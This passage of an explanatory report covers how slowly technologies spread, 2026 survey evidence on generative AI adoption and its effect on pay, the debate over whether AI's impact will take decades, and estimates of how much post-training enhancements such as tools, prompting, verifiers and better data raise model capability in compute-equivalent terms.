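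The J-curve is another reason for forecasters to treat official productivity figures as a late signal, because the figures are most likely to understate a technology's effect while firms are reorganising fastest.

### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay varied widely between technologies and between countries, and was shorter for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, including recent digital and energy technologies. It finds an average delay of 41 years and also finds that the delay has shortened over time.

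In these studies, the delay ends when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most firms or households there use it. Graphs of a technology's use over time have similar shapes across countries, but the curve lies further to the right where the technology arrived later and lower where it is used less intensively. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, by Comin and Mestieri, uses these differences to separate the delay in arrival from the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

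Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, but the gap in how much they use it has widened. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's study, developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. A country can import a few computers quickly, but to use them throughout the economy it needs electricity, trained staff and firms organised to benefit from them, much of which it can't simply import.

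Gaps between countries also appear to close faster than they used to. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how quickly countries with low use of a technology catch up with the others. The gap closed by an average of 4% a year, a rate that halves it in about 17 years. The rate was three times as high for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

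Some of the apparent acceleration may be an artefact of the data. A technology invented in 1990 cannot have shown a fifty-year delay by 2020. Countries that will adopt it late may be missing from the average, which would make recent delays look shorter than they will turn out to be. Still, the studies agree that delays have shortened, and cheaper transport and communication are plausible reasons.

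### Why the number of years does not carry over

The length of a delay depends heavily on the starting date. Electricity's delay was forty years counting from Edison's first sales, but only about 25 counting from 1894, the date Jovanovic and Rousseau use. The figures for computers are almost the same, since the revival of the mid-1990s came more than forty years after the first commercial computers and about 25 years after the microprocessor. The claim that a general-purpose technology takes forty years to matter therefore relies on the earlier starting date, although the later one is equally defensible.

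The answer also depends on which effect is meant. By Crafts's figures, computers were already adding noticeably to growth in the 1970s and 1980s, when Solow could not see them in the statistics. Any spillovers to users came later. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the delay before a large effect on productivity as substantial for steam and electricity, but not for computing. These three cases show that the delay varies between technologies, though they are too few to establish a trend.

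The reasons for past delays are a better guide to a new technology than the length of those delays. Firms will still have to pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it, and may still wait for a lower price or for a supplier to move first. How long this takes can differ greatly between two uses of the same machine. A secretary could replace a typewriter with a word processor and keep writing the same letters at the same desk, but a shop that started selling online needed a new warehouse, new delivery arrangements and different staff.

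The cost of reorganising can also change. The mail-order company in the example spent 20 units of work on its new system. If it could have bought a finished system for five units, measured productivity would have fallen less and recovered sooner. A forecast that AI will take the same forty years as electricity rests on an assumption, usually unstated, that firms will need about as much reorganisation as factories did and will find it about as hard. Testing that assumption requires evidence from the firms now adopting AI.

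## How fast AI is being adopted, and whether it will take decades

By the spring of 2026, most American adults under 65 used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request), but only for a small part of their working time. Economists in Denmark had found no measurable change in users' pay. AI can therefore look like the fastest-spreading technology in history or like a disappointment, depending on which of these facts is quoted as "the adoption rate".

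Several groups collect figures on AI adoption. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* takes hours of use from the same survey. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, and TechInformed reported a recent result from a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. To study pay, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) matches a survey of Danish workers to official earnings records.

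| What they measured | Latest figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Work hours in which people use it | 6.3% | April–June 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours it saves, by users' own estimates | 2.2% | April–June 2026 | The FRED Blog |
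| US firms that use AI | Just over 21% | April–June 2026 | TechInformed |
| Average effect on Danish users' pay and hours | About zero, and at most 2% | December 2024 | Humlum and Vestergaard |

### Many users, few hours

Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of American workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28% to 39%. The share of work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period. Most of that growth came from new users. Bick and colleagues found that average weekly hours of use among people who use AI at work had stayed flat since November 2024.

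If the 39% work average hours, they use AI for an average of about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week and save a little over two hours. But use varies widely. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026, half used AI at work but only 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

Even small time savings could matter for the economy. The share of work hours saved by AI rose from 1.6% to 2.2% between early 2025 and early 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). If workers used all the additional time productively, it would add about half a percentage point to a year's productivity growth, close to the 0.56 points a year that Crafts credited to electricity between 1899 and 1929. But these figures are based on workers' guesses about how long tasks would have taken without AI, and workers may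 spend some of the saved time on longer breaks.

Bick and colleagues also asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did with AI. They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. But even for reading documents to gather technical information, the task with the highest rate of AI use, only 61% of the people who do the task use AI.

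People with the same job often differ in which tasks they use AI for. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the worker's identity together explain 44%. Among users, those who started at least six months earlier use AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, and a typical worker has 4.7 tasks. People may therefore use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, although the early starters may have been keener to begin with.

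AI developers also publish usage figures, which they get by sorting users' conversations into types of work. Bick and colleagues compared the survey with such data for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot and found little agreement. For example, more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations fell under editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes editing. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a contract is drafting a legal document, but the conversation may be counted as editing because the sorting software usually has no information about the user's occupation. The logs also exclude people who don't use AI, so they are a poor guide to how far it has spread within an occupation.

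### Why firms report less use than workers

Between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate among firms is less than half the rate among workers, partly because most firms are small and large ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, puts the rate at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

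Workers also use AI without their employer's involvement. At Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work. A manager who fills in the Census Bureau's form may not know about such use.

The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025, so earlier official figures are not comparable with later ones. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could have answered no in October and yes in December. Part of the rise from about 9% in mid-2025 to 18% at the end of the year therefore comes from the new wording. Adoption was still growing quickly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that it rose by 68% under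 the old question in the year to September 2025.

Under the new question, the adoption rate rose from 18% around the turn of the year to just over 21% in the spring, close to what firms had predicted. If it kept rising by three percentage points every six months, half of American firms would be using AI in about five years. But adoption seldom follows a straight line, and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for only one minor purpose.

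### Little change yet in pay and employment

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should have an effect early, including accountants, journalists, office clerks and software developers. They compared how pay changed after the release of ChatGPT for workers who took up chatbots and for similar workers who did not. The estimated differences in pay growth centred on zero, even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings.

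Chatbot users' work changed more than their pay did. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users who changed occupations saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points more than other employed workers did, but too few changed occupations to raise the average.

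Pay is an imperfect measure of productivity, because an employer may keep the gain or pass it on late. The result is still strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots. It is weak evidence about 2026, because the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents that work on their own for hours came into common use.

Some economists worry that AI is already taking jobs from young people, because early-career employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to it. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Researchers at SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found in 2026 that US employment in highly exposed occupations was fairly stable. Jobs that involve a lot of coding were still growing in number, but more slowly than before.

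National productivity figures are harder to interpret. In March 2026 the economist Alex Imas changed his mind about them after a large upward revision, and he now sees signs of gains from AI in the American data (Imas 2026, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). But the revision may have other causes, and the modest time savings that workers report could explain only a modest acceleration.

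Humlum and Vestergaard think the lack of visible gains fits the early part of the productivity J-curve, when firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. They cite McElheran and colleagues (2025), who used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 to study the use of AI in production by American manufacturers. Manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first, with the losses concentrated among older businesses, but those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster. Some of that faster growth may be survivorship bias, because the comparison leaves out firms that adopted AI and then closed. The J-curve is also an easy explanation to invoke, because almost any disappointing result fits it until the promised gains fail to arrive.

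### From a capable model to a useful product

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects of AI to take decades. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that better AI methods do not turn directly into useful applications. For instance, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work involves tasks such as preparing filings, which have no single correct answer.

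Real-world experience also takes time to collect. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by trial and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to make the cars safe enough for each new stage of testing on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many business tasks to fall in between. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each one.

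One objection is that AI agents can do part of this work. An insurer that wants to connect a model to its claims records could have an agent read the manuals for the old software, write the connecting program and test it. The blogger theahura goes further in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), a reply to views like Narayanan and Kapoor's, and sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person does, including managing other AIs. If a skill isn't written down, a developer can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings.

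Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. In a September 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also point out that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

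An agent might cut the insurer's programming from six months to two weeks, but the insurer would still need its lawyers' permission to use customers' medical records and its managers' agreement on who handles complaints. Surveys in 2026 measure whether firms use AI, not how long they took to set it up, so they don't show how much of the delay agents will remove. The Danish data supports the view that employers' efforts affect adoption. Chatbot use was almost twice as common where employers promoted it, and 93% of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged their use and provided both their own chatbot and training. Some of this gap may exist because employers promoted chatbots where workers already wanted them.

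### Instant access and slow habits

AI companies can reach anyone who already has a phone or a computer, so they avoid one of the largest costs of electrification, which was running wires to every customer. In an earlier paper based on data from late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that people had taken up generative AI at work as fast as they took up the personal computer. Overall use, including use at home, had spread faster than that of either the computer or the internet.

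Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Personal computers were expensive and chatbots can be free, so the same number of users may indicate much less commitment to chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, saying that it took about another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

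That last example also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. When OpenAI released GPT-5, its software began to choose the right kind of model automatically, and by their own account the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. The product change removed the obstacle without requiring users to change their habits.

The 2026 figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on how little people use AI, since more than 90% of work hours still involve no AI. They give less support to the idea that habits change too slowly to matter for years, because hours of use grew by about half in under two years. Access is no longer much of an obstacle in rich countries, so the remaining delay depends on whether and how people and firms use AI.

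### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution can be sensible. The software company Epic found it accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in the test data was often a sign that the doctor had recognised the sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

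Most American doctors now use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of this use is routine, such as turning dictated notes into text. Only about 12% of doctors in a 2024 survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year before.

Bick and colleagues' survey largely supports this. They calculated the share of workers who would use AI for each task if use depended only on how much language models could help, and compared it with the share who actually do.

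| Task | Expected use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing medical treatments or devices | 26% | 5% |
| Evaluating patients' or clients' conditions | 18% | 4% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 28% | 50% |
| Testing sites or materials for environmental hazards | 9% | 38% |

Workers use AI far less than expected for the medical tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But they use it more than expected for legal research and environmental testing, where mistakes can also be serious. Receptionists, whose mistakes are rarely dangerous, hardly use it (8%, against an expected 54%). Danger is one reason for slow adoption, but privacy rules, employers' policies and workers' freedom to choose their tools probably matter too.

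### Old firms and new ones

The argument that AI adoption will take decades depends most on how slowly organisations change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that firms using AI will similarly have to change how they divide work, train people and check results.

New firms may be able to skip this step. A manufacturer building a new factory in 1910 had no steam plant to protect, and an accounting firm founded in 2026 can arrange its work around AI from the start. If such firms can charge much less, they could take customers from older firms long before those firms finish reorganising. McElheran and colleagues' finding that older manufacturers suffered most of the early losses makes this more plausible.

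A new firm still faces the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An AI-based law firm can prepare a case in a day, but it waits as long as any other firm for a court date. They add that in competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more documents, which adds work without making anyone better off. New firms also need years to win customers and raise money, as the manufacturers who built electric factories did.

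Figures on American firms do not yet show new firms adopting AI much faster than established ones. Larger firms are more likely to use AI than small ones, and most new firms are small. This is only indirect evidence, because a survey that counts users cannot distinguish a start-up that runs almost entirely on AI from a bank where one department has a chatbot. For now, the claim that firms need decades to reorganise is based mainly on historical evidence.

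### Software as the fast case

Software development should be among the first kinds of work to change, because programmers work on computers, can often test their results within minutes and rarely need a regulator's permission. By mid-2026, about 80% of American software developers used generative AI at work. AI companies use it most, and they say AI now writes much of their code.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, see software as a test of their view, since AI has spread exceptionally fast there without causing mass layoffs. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering the result. AI mainly shortens execution. Suppose a new feature takes three days to plan, five to write, and two to review and release. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole job takes five and a half days instead of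 ten, which is less than twice as fast.

Better models could shorten the other stages too. If agents also halved the time for planning, review and release, the feature would take three days. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that more capable models alone will not be enough to automate these stages, while theahura thinks no human task is safe from automation. So far, employment figures for 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but programmers could keep their jobs even if AI did most of the work, as long as cheaper software led customers to order much more of it.

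AI companies have taken a few years at most to adopt AI for writing code. They are an unusually favourable case because they own the models, employ people who understand them and can change their procedures without asking anyone, while a hospital has none of these advantages. Still, their experience shows that not every organisation needs decades to reorganise around AI.

### Whether the delay will last decades

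Modern chatbots have been on the market for four years. That is too short to confirm a forecast about decades, because at this stage a technology that will take ten years to spread can look much like one that will take thirty. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the full change could take a century. The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

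The objection is fair, and the evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Broad effects on pay and employment lag well behind what models can do, and the lag is longest in some of the fields where mistakes are dangerous. In other fields, the length of the lag depends on whether agents and new firms can avoid the reorganisation that slowed earlier technologies, which the 2026 surveys do not measure.

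Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their forecast of slow adoption to every harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that their case on misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. Their case depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well hospitals, power grids and other targets can withstand an attack.

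## Measuring improvement after training in units of training compute

Attackers can use a better technique as soon as somebody discovers it. How much this matters depends on how far a technique can improve a model whose training has ended. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas tried to measure this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, using published results for models from about 2020 to 2023.

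Improvements on different tasks are hard to compare. One team might report that a calculator adds 10 percentage points to a model's arithmetic score, and another that a web browser adds 10 points on factual questions. Training a slightly larger model could be enough to match the first improvement, while matching the second could take far more training compute. The four researchers therefore expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain.

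### How the ratio works

They define the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement as

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute that went into training the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced one. Suppose a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 40% on a chemistry test, and 55% once it can use a search engine. If a plain model would need 5 × 10^23 FLOP to score 55%, the gain is 5.

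The comparison should use plain models that make the best use of their compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the number of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words the model is trained on. A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, and some balance between the two gives the best result. If the plain models are badly balanced, extra compute will look less useful than it is, and the estimated gain will be too high.

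Davidson and colleagues searched other researchers' papers, instead of running their own experiments, for cases in which a small model with an enhancement outperformed a larger model without it. If an enhanced model trained with 10^22 FLOP beats a plain one trained with 2 × 10^23, the enhancement is worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but it could be worth 25-fold or 500-fold. Most of their figures are lower bounds of this kind.

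### Five kinds of enhancement

*Tools* give a model access to other software. To make WebGPT, for example, researchers trained GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. Another technique lets a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts text.

*Prompting* changes only what the user types. The user can include a few solved examples or show the model how to reason step by step.

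*Agent software* organises a model's work on a longer task. When the agent LATS writes a program, it tries several next steps, tests the code, has the model reflect on what went wrong and returns to the most promising attempt.

*Choosing among solutions* means generating many answers and submitting the best. AlphaCode, a programming system, writes thousands of programs and discards those that fail the example tests. It then groups the rest by how they behave and submits one from each of the ten largest groups.

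*Better data* means improving the examples used for further training. A small model called Orca learned from detailed explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Other models wrote their own programming puzzles and solutions, then trained on the solutions that worked when run.

The table gives the gain from each technique on tests that suited it. It also gives the one-time compute needed to add the technique, as a share of the original training compute, and the compute the model then needs to answer, as a multiple of what it needed before.

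| Kind | Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | >20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| | WebGPT | >13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| | Looking up similar text | >43 | <3.3% | <1.1 |
| Prompting | A few solved examples | >26 | 0 | 5–50 |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | >9 | 0 | Up to 10 |
| Agent software | LATS | >10 | 0 | 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | Verifier that rates 100 solutions | >26 | 0.05% | 200 |
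| | The same, with feedback on each step | 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| | AlphaCode's selection | 6 | 0.45% | <2 |
| Better data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers | 5 on easier tests, >67 on harder ones | 10% | 1 |
| | Explanations from a larger model | 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| | Puzzles the model wrote itself | >22 | 0.04% | 1 |

Nine of these twelve enhancements took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. The compute needed to run them varies far more. For step feedback and AlphaCode's selection, the table's baseline is a system that already generated many solutions, so the low figures do not mean that the whole system takes little compute to run.

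### A small model with a verifier

In 2021, OpenAI researchers tested GPT-3 models of two sizes on school math word problems. They had each model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 practice problems, then trained a copy of the model, called the *verifier*, to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose the one it rated highest.

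The model with about 6 billion parameters and a verifier did better than the model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier, although the researchers had trained both on the practice problems. Both had read 300 billion tokens in pre-training, so the ratio of their training compute is simply the ratio of their sizes:

175 / 6.7 ≈ 26

The smaller model has exactly 6.7 billion parameters, so the answer is 26 rather than 29. It outperformed the larger model, so the gain is more than 26.

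The researchers trained the verifier on 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens per solution. This comes to 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion tokens used in pre-training.

The small model with its verifier uses nearly eight times as much compute per question as the large model. The small model has to write 100 solutions and the verifier has to read them all, which takes about 200 times as much compute as having the small model write one solution. The large model needs only 26 times as much.

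Whether the small model uses less compute overall depends on how many questions it answers. A common approximation is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. On that basis, the small model takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP less to train than the large one, but about 5 × 10^14 FLOP more to answer each question. Its owner would have to ask more than 600 million questions before the extra compute used to answer them cancelled out the saving in training. A company with many customers might prefer to train the large model, but someone who needs a few hundred answers would use much less compute with the small one.

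### Drawing a line through the scores

A verifier trained only on final answers may favour solutions that were right by luck. In 2023, OpenAI researchers instead paid people to judge every step of the reasoning, and a verifier trained on those judgements chose correct solutions about 8 percentage points more often. Davidson and colleagues had no convenient larger model to compare against for a lower bound, so they estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same gain.

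The same study included a larger model with about 200 times the training compute. With an ordinary verifier it scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller one, so 200 times the compute had bought 20 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the gain from step feedback is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

A 200-fold increase is a little more than seven and a half doublings, so each doubling adds about 2.6 points. An eight-point gain therefore takes about three doublings, or roughly eight times the compute.

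This enhancement used only about 0.001% of the compute of the original training, but data labellers had to judge 800,000 steps. At five seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. The cost estimates include only compute, not such labour.

This method is called log-linear because the score rises in a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *s* points to a plain model's score, and an enhancement adds *d* points, the gain is 10^(*d*/*s*). The formula gives sensible answers when plain models improve steadily with more compute, but if they hardly improve, *s* is small and the calculated gain can be enormous.

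This happened with Minerva, a version of Google's language model PaLM. Software that prepares text for training often deletes the symbols in mathematical formulas. Google's researchers kept the symbols in a large collection of scientific papers and trained PaLM further on it. They also used *majority voting*, in which the model solves a problem many times and submits its most common answer. The log-linear estimates for the two techniques were:

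| Test | Further training | Further training and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | 5 | 12 |

The smallest PaLM has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Multiplying this by 1,200,000 gives 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 450 times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs have only recently passed. The plain models behind the estimate differed in training compute by a factor of 67, so the estimate extends the line to almost 18,000 times the compute of the largest one.

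The figure depends heavily on how much plain models gain from more compute, even when the enhanced model performs equally well. Suppose an enhancement adds 24 points to a model's score. The formula gives 10^6, or a million, if plain models gain 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but only 100 if they gain 12 points. Davidson and colleagues considered some of the Minerva estimates implausibly high. The lower bound of 67 is more trustworthy because it comes from a direct comparison, in which the smallest Minerva, without majority voting, outperformed the largest PaLM on the two harder tests.

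Later research suggests that scores often follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, rising slowly with compute at first, then steeply, and flattening near the top. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 7,000 models and found that the best scores attainable at each level of pre-training compute fit such a curve well. A straight line drawn through the slow early part will greatly overestimate the compute needed for a higher score, which may have happened on MATH.

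Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also uses an S-shaped curve. It estimates that training a model to reason at length is equivalent to multiplying its training compute by very roughly 10, with a range from 1 to 100. According to Epoch AI, a very large gain may correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out, because there is not enough text to train on.

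### Weak comparisons and narrow tests

Another problem is that the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made it a weaker baseline than expected for its training compute. Davidson and colleagues had used PaLM to estimate the gain from step-by-step reasoning, and they repeated the calculation with a family of models whose size and training text they expected to be better balanced. The gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests, compared with 9 or more on several tests with PaLM. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests, since most of the new ones involved less mathematics.

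On the eighth test, a set of algebra questions, step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The calculated gain was only 0.05, which would mean that the reasoning made the model much worse. The calculation made no sense for this test because, without step-by-step reasoning, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one.

Many enhancements help only with certain tasks. Toolformer had access to a translation system but did not translate significantly better. Looking up similar text gave a gain of 43 on one dataset and almost none on two others. More training compute usually improves a model on a much wider range of tasks, so a gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute.

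The choice of tests probably makes the published gains too high on average. Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well, and are more likely to compare it with a larger model if the comparison is flattering. Davidson and colleagues then kept the highest gain within each test. Taking the highest is reasonable for lower bounds, because the true gain has to exceed all of them, but it doesn't correct for tests that the inventors left out.

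The measure can also miss an improvement completely. In one experiment, researchers connected GPT-4 to the internet and to laboratory equipment, and the resulting agent planned and carried out chemical syntheses. A model that only produces text cannot run laboratory equipment, however much compute its developer uses to train it, so C′ does not exist and the gain is undefined. New abilities like this may matter more for misuse than any improvement in the table.

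Finally, the gain can change with model size. Step-by-step reasoning generally helped larger models more, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. An estimate from a small model may therefore be too low for a large one.

Controlled pre-training experiments show that the compute saved by an algorithmic improvement can depend heavily on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach one level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. They conclude that a gain should be reported as a function of compute, since a single number holds only at one scale. Josephson (2025) reached a similar view in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*,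 after finding that three common pre-training improvements had a combined gain of 3.5 on a small model, while the largest historical gains appeared only at large scale.

Neither study tested enhancements added after training, so the evidence for such enhancements is indirect. It still means a regulator could not safely apply a gain measured on a 2021 model to a model trained with a thousand times the compute.

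### Why gains cannot simply be multiplied

Toolformer's gain of more than 20 and the verifier's gain of more than 26 would multiply to a combined gain of more than 520 only if each technique helped just as much when the other was already in use.

The gains from different techniques usually overlap. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 arithmetic problems wrong, and a calculator and a verifier would each correct 20 of those mistakes. If 15 of the mistakes they correct are the same, the two together correct 25, so adding the second technique corrects only 5 more.

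Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns of this kind but had too little data to measure them. Gundlach and colleagues later measured them for changes to pre-training. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7x, but the actual gain was 7.9x.

The largest entry in the 2023 summary that does not come from Minerva is for InstructGPT, and it also relies on multiplication. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, first on human examples and then on people's ratings of its answers. Davidson and colleagues list its gain as more than 3,900, apparently by multiplying 30 for the examples by 130 for the ratings, but the calculation in their footnote multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the score measured how often people preferred the model's answers, which the second stage of training aimed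 to increase, and InstructGPT gained little or nothing on many other language tests.

Techniques that address different weaknesses may still work well together. Besides searching the web, WebGPT could write several answers and submit the one that a trained reward model rated highest. On a test of truthfulness, this combination improved a small model more than a 220-fold increase in training compute did. Agents likewise combine prompts, tools and memory, and might be useless if any one of these were missing. There is no standard discount to apply when combining separate gains, and nobody has established an upper limit on the total.

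### What has changed since 2023

Developers now use a similar ratio when they design new models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tests a change to pre-training on a series of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Engineers first fit a curve to the prediction errors of unmodified models, of the form

error = *a* × compute^*b* + *c*

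where *b* is negative, so that the error falls towards *c* as compute grows. They then read off how much compute an unmodified model would need to match the modified one, and divide by the compute actually used. If the modified model took 2 × 10^20 FLOP and the curve gives 3 × 10^20, the ratio is 1.5. Reflection AI treats differences of up to 5% as noise, and accepts a change only if it helps reliably across sizes.

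This avoids several weaknesses of the 2023 estimates, because the engineers change one thing at a time and compare models from the same family. But the ratio measures how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to whether it can find a security flaw or plan an experiment. Nobody has published equally careful measurements of the five kinds of enhancement on current models.

Some techniques from the table may now add less, because developers have built them into their models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that post-training now teaches models to do what agent software used to organise for them, such as deciding what to try next and recovering from a failed step. If so, elaborate agent software should help a new model less than it helped GPT-3.5. But agent software has become much more complex since 2023, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues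 point out, so the gain of 10 for LATS is a poor guide to what the best agents add today.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models straight from pre-training scored close to the best post-trained models with the same pre-training compute on tests of knowledge, but far below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. The best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute was fairly stable over time on four of six tests, but it kept rising in mathematics.

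This pattern agrees with the 2023 table, where the largest gains were also in mathematics. It doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, since newer models may also have learned from better pre-training data. The stable results on the other tests are a reason not to assume every ability will keep improving at the same rate. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel use the compute-equivalent gain to predict such improvements, and admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

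The amount of compute used for post-training has changed most clearly. Reflection AI pre-trained its model Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. It then ran reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, for another four weeks on about 10,500 chips. Post-training therefore took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pre-training. Chips often work less efficiently when a model is generating its own attempts, so the ratio in FLOP may be smaller, but post-training clearly used more than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The 2023 techniques that need little compute still exist alongside such compute-intensive ones.

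### Who can afford an enhancement

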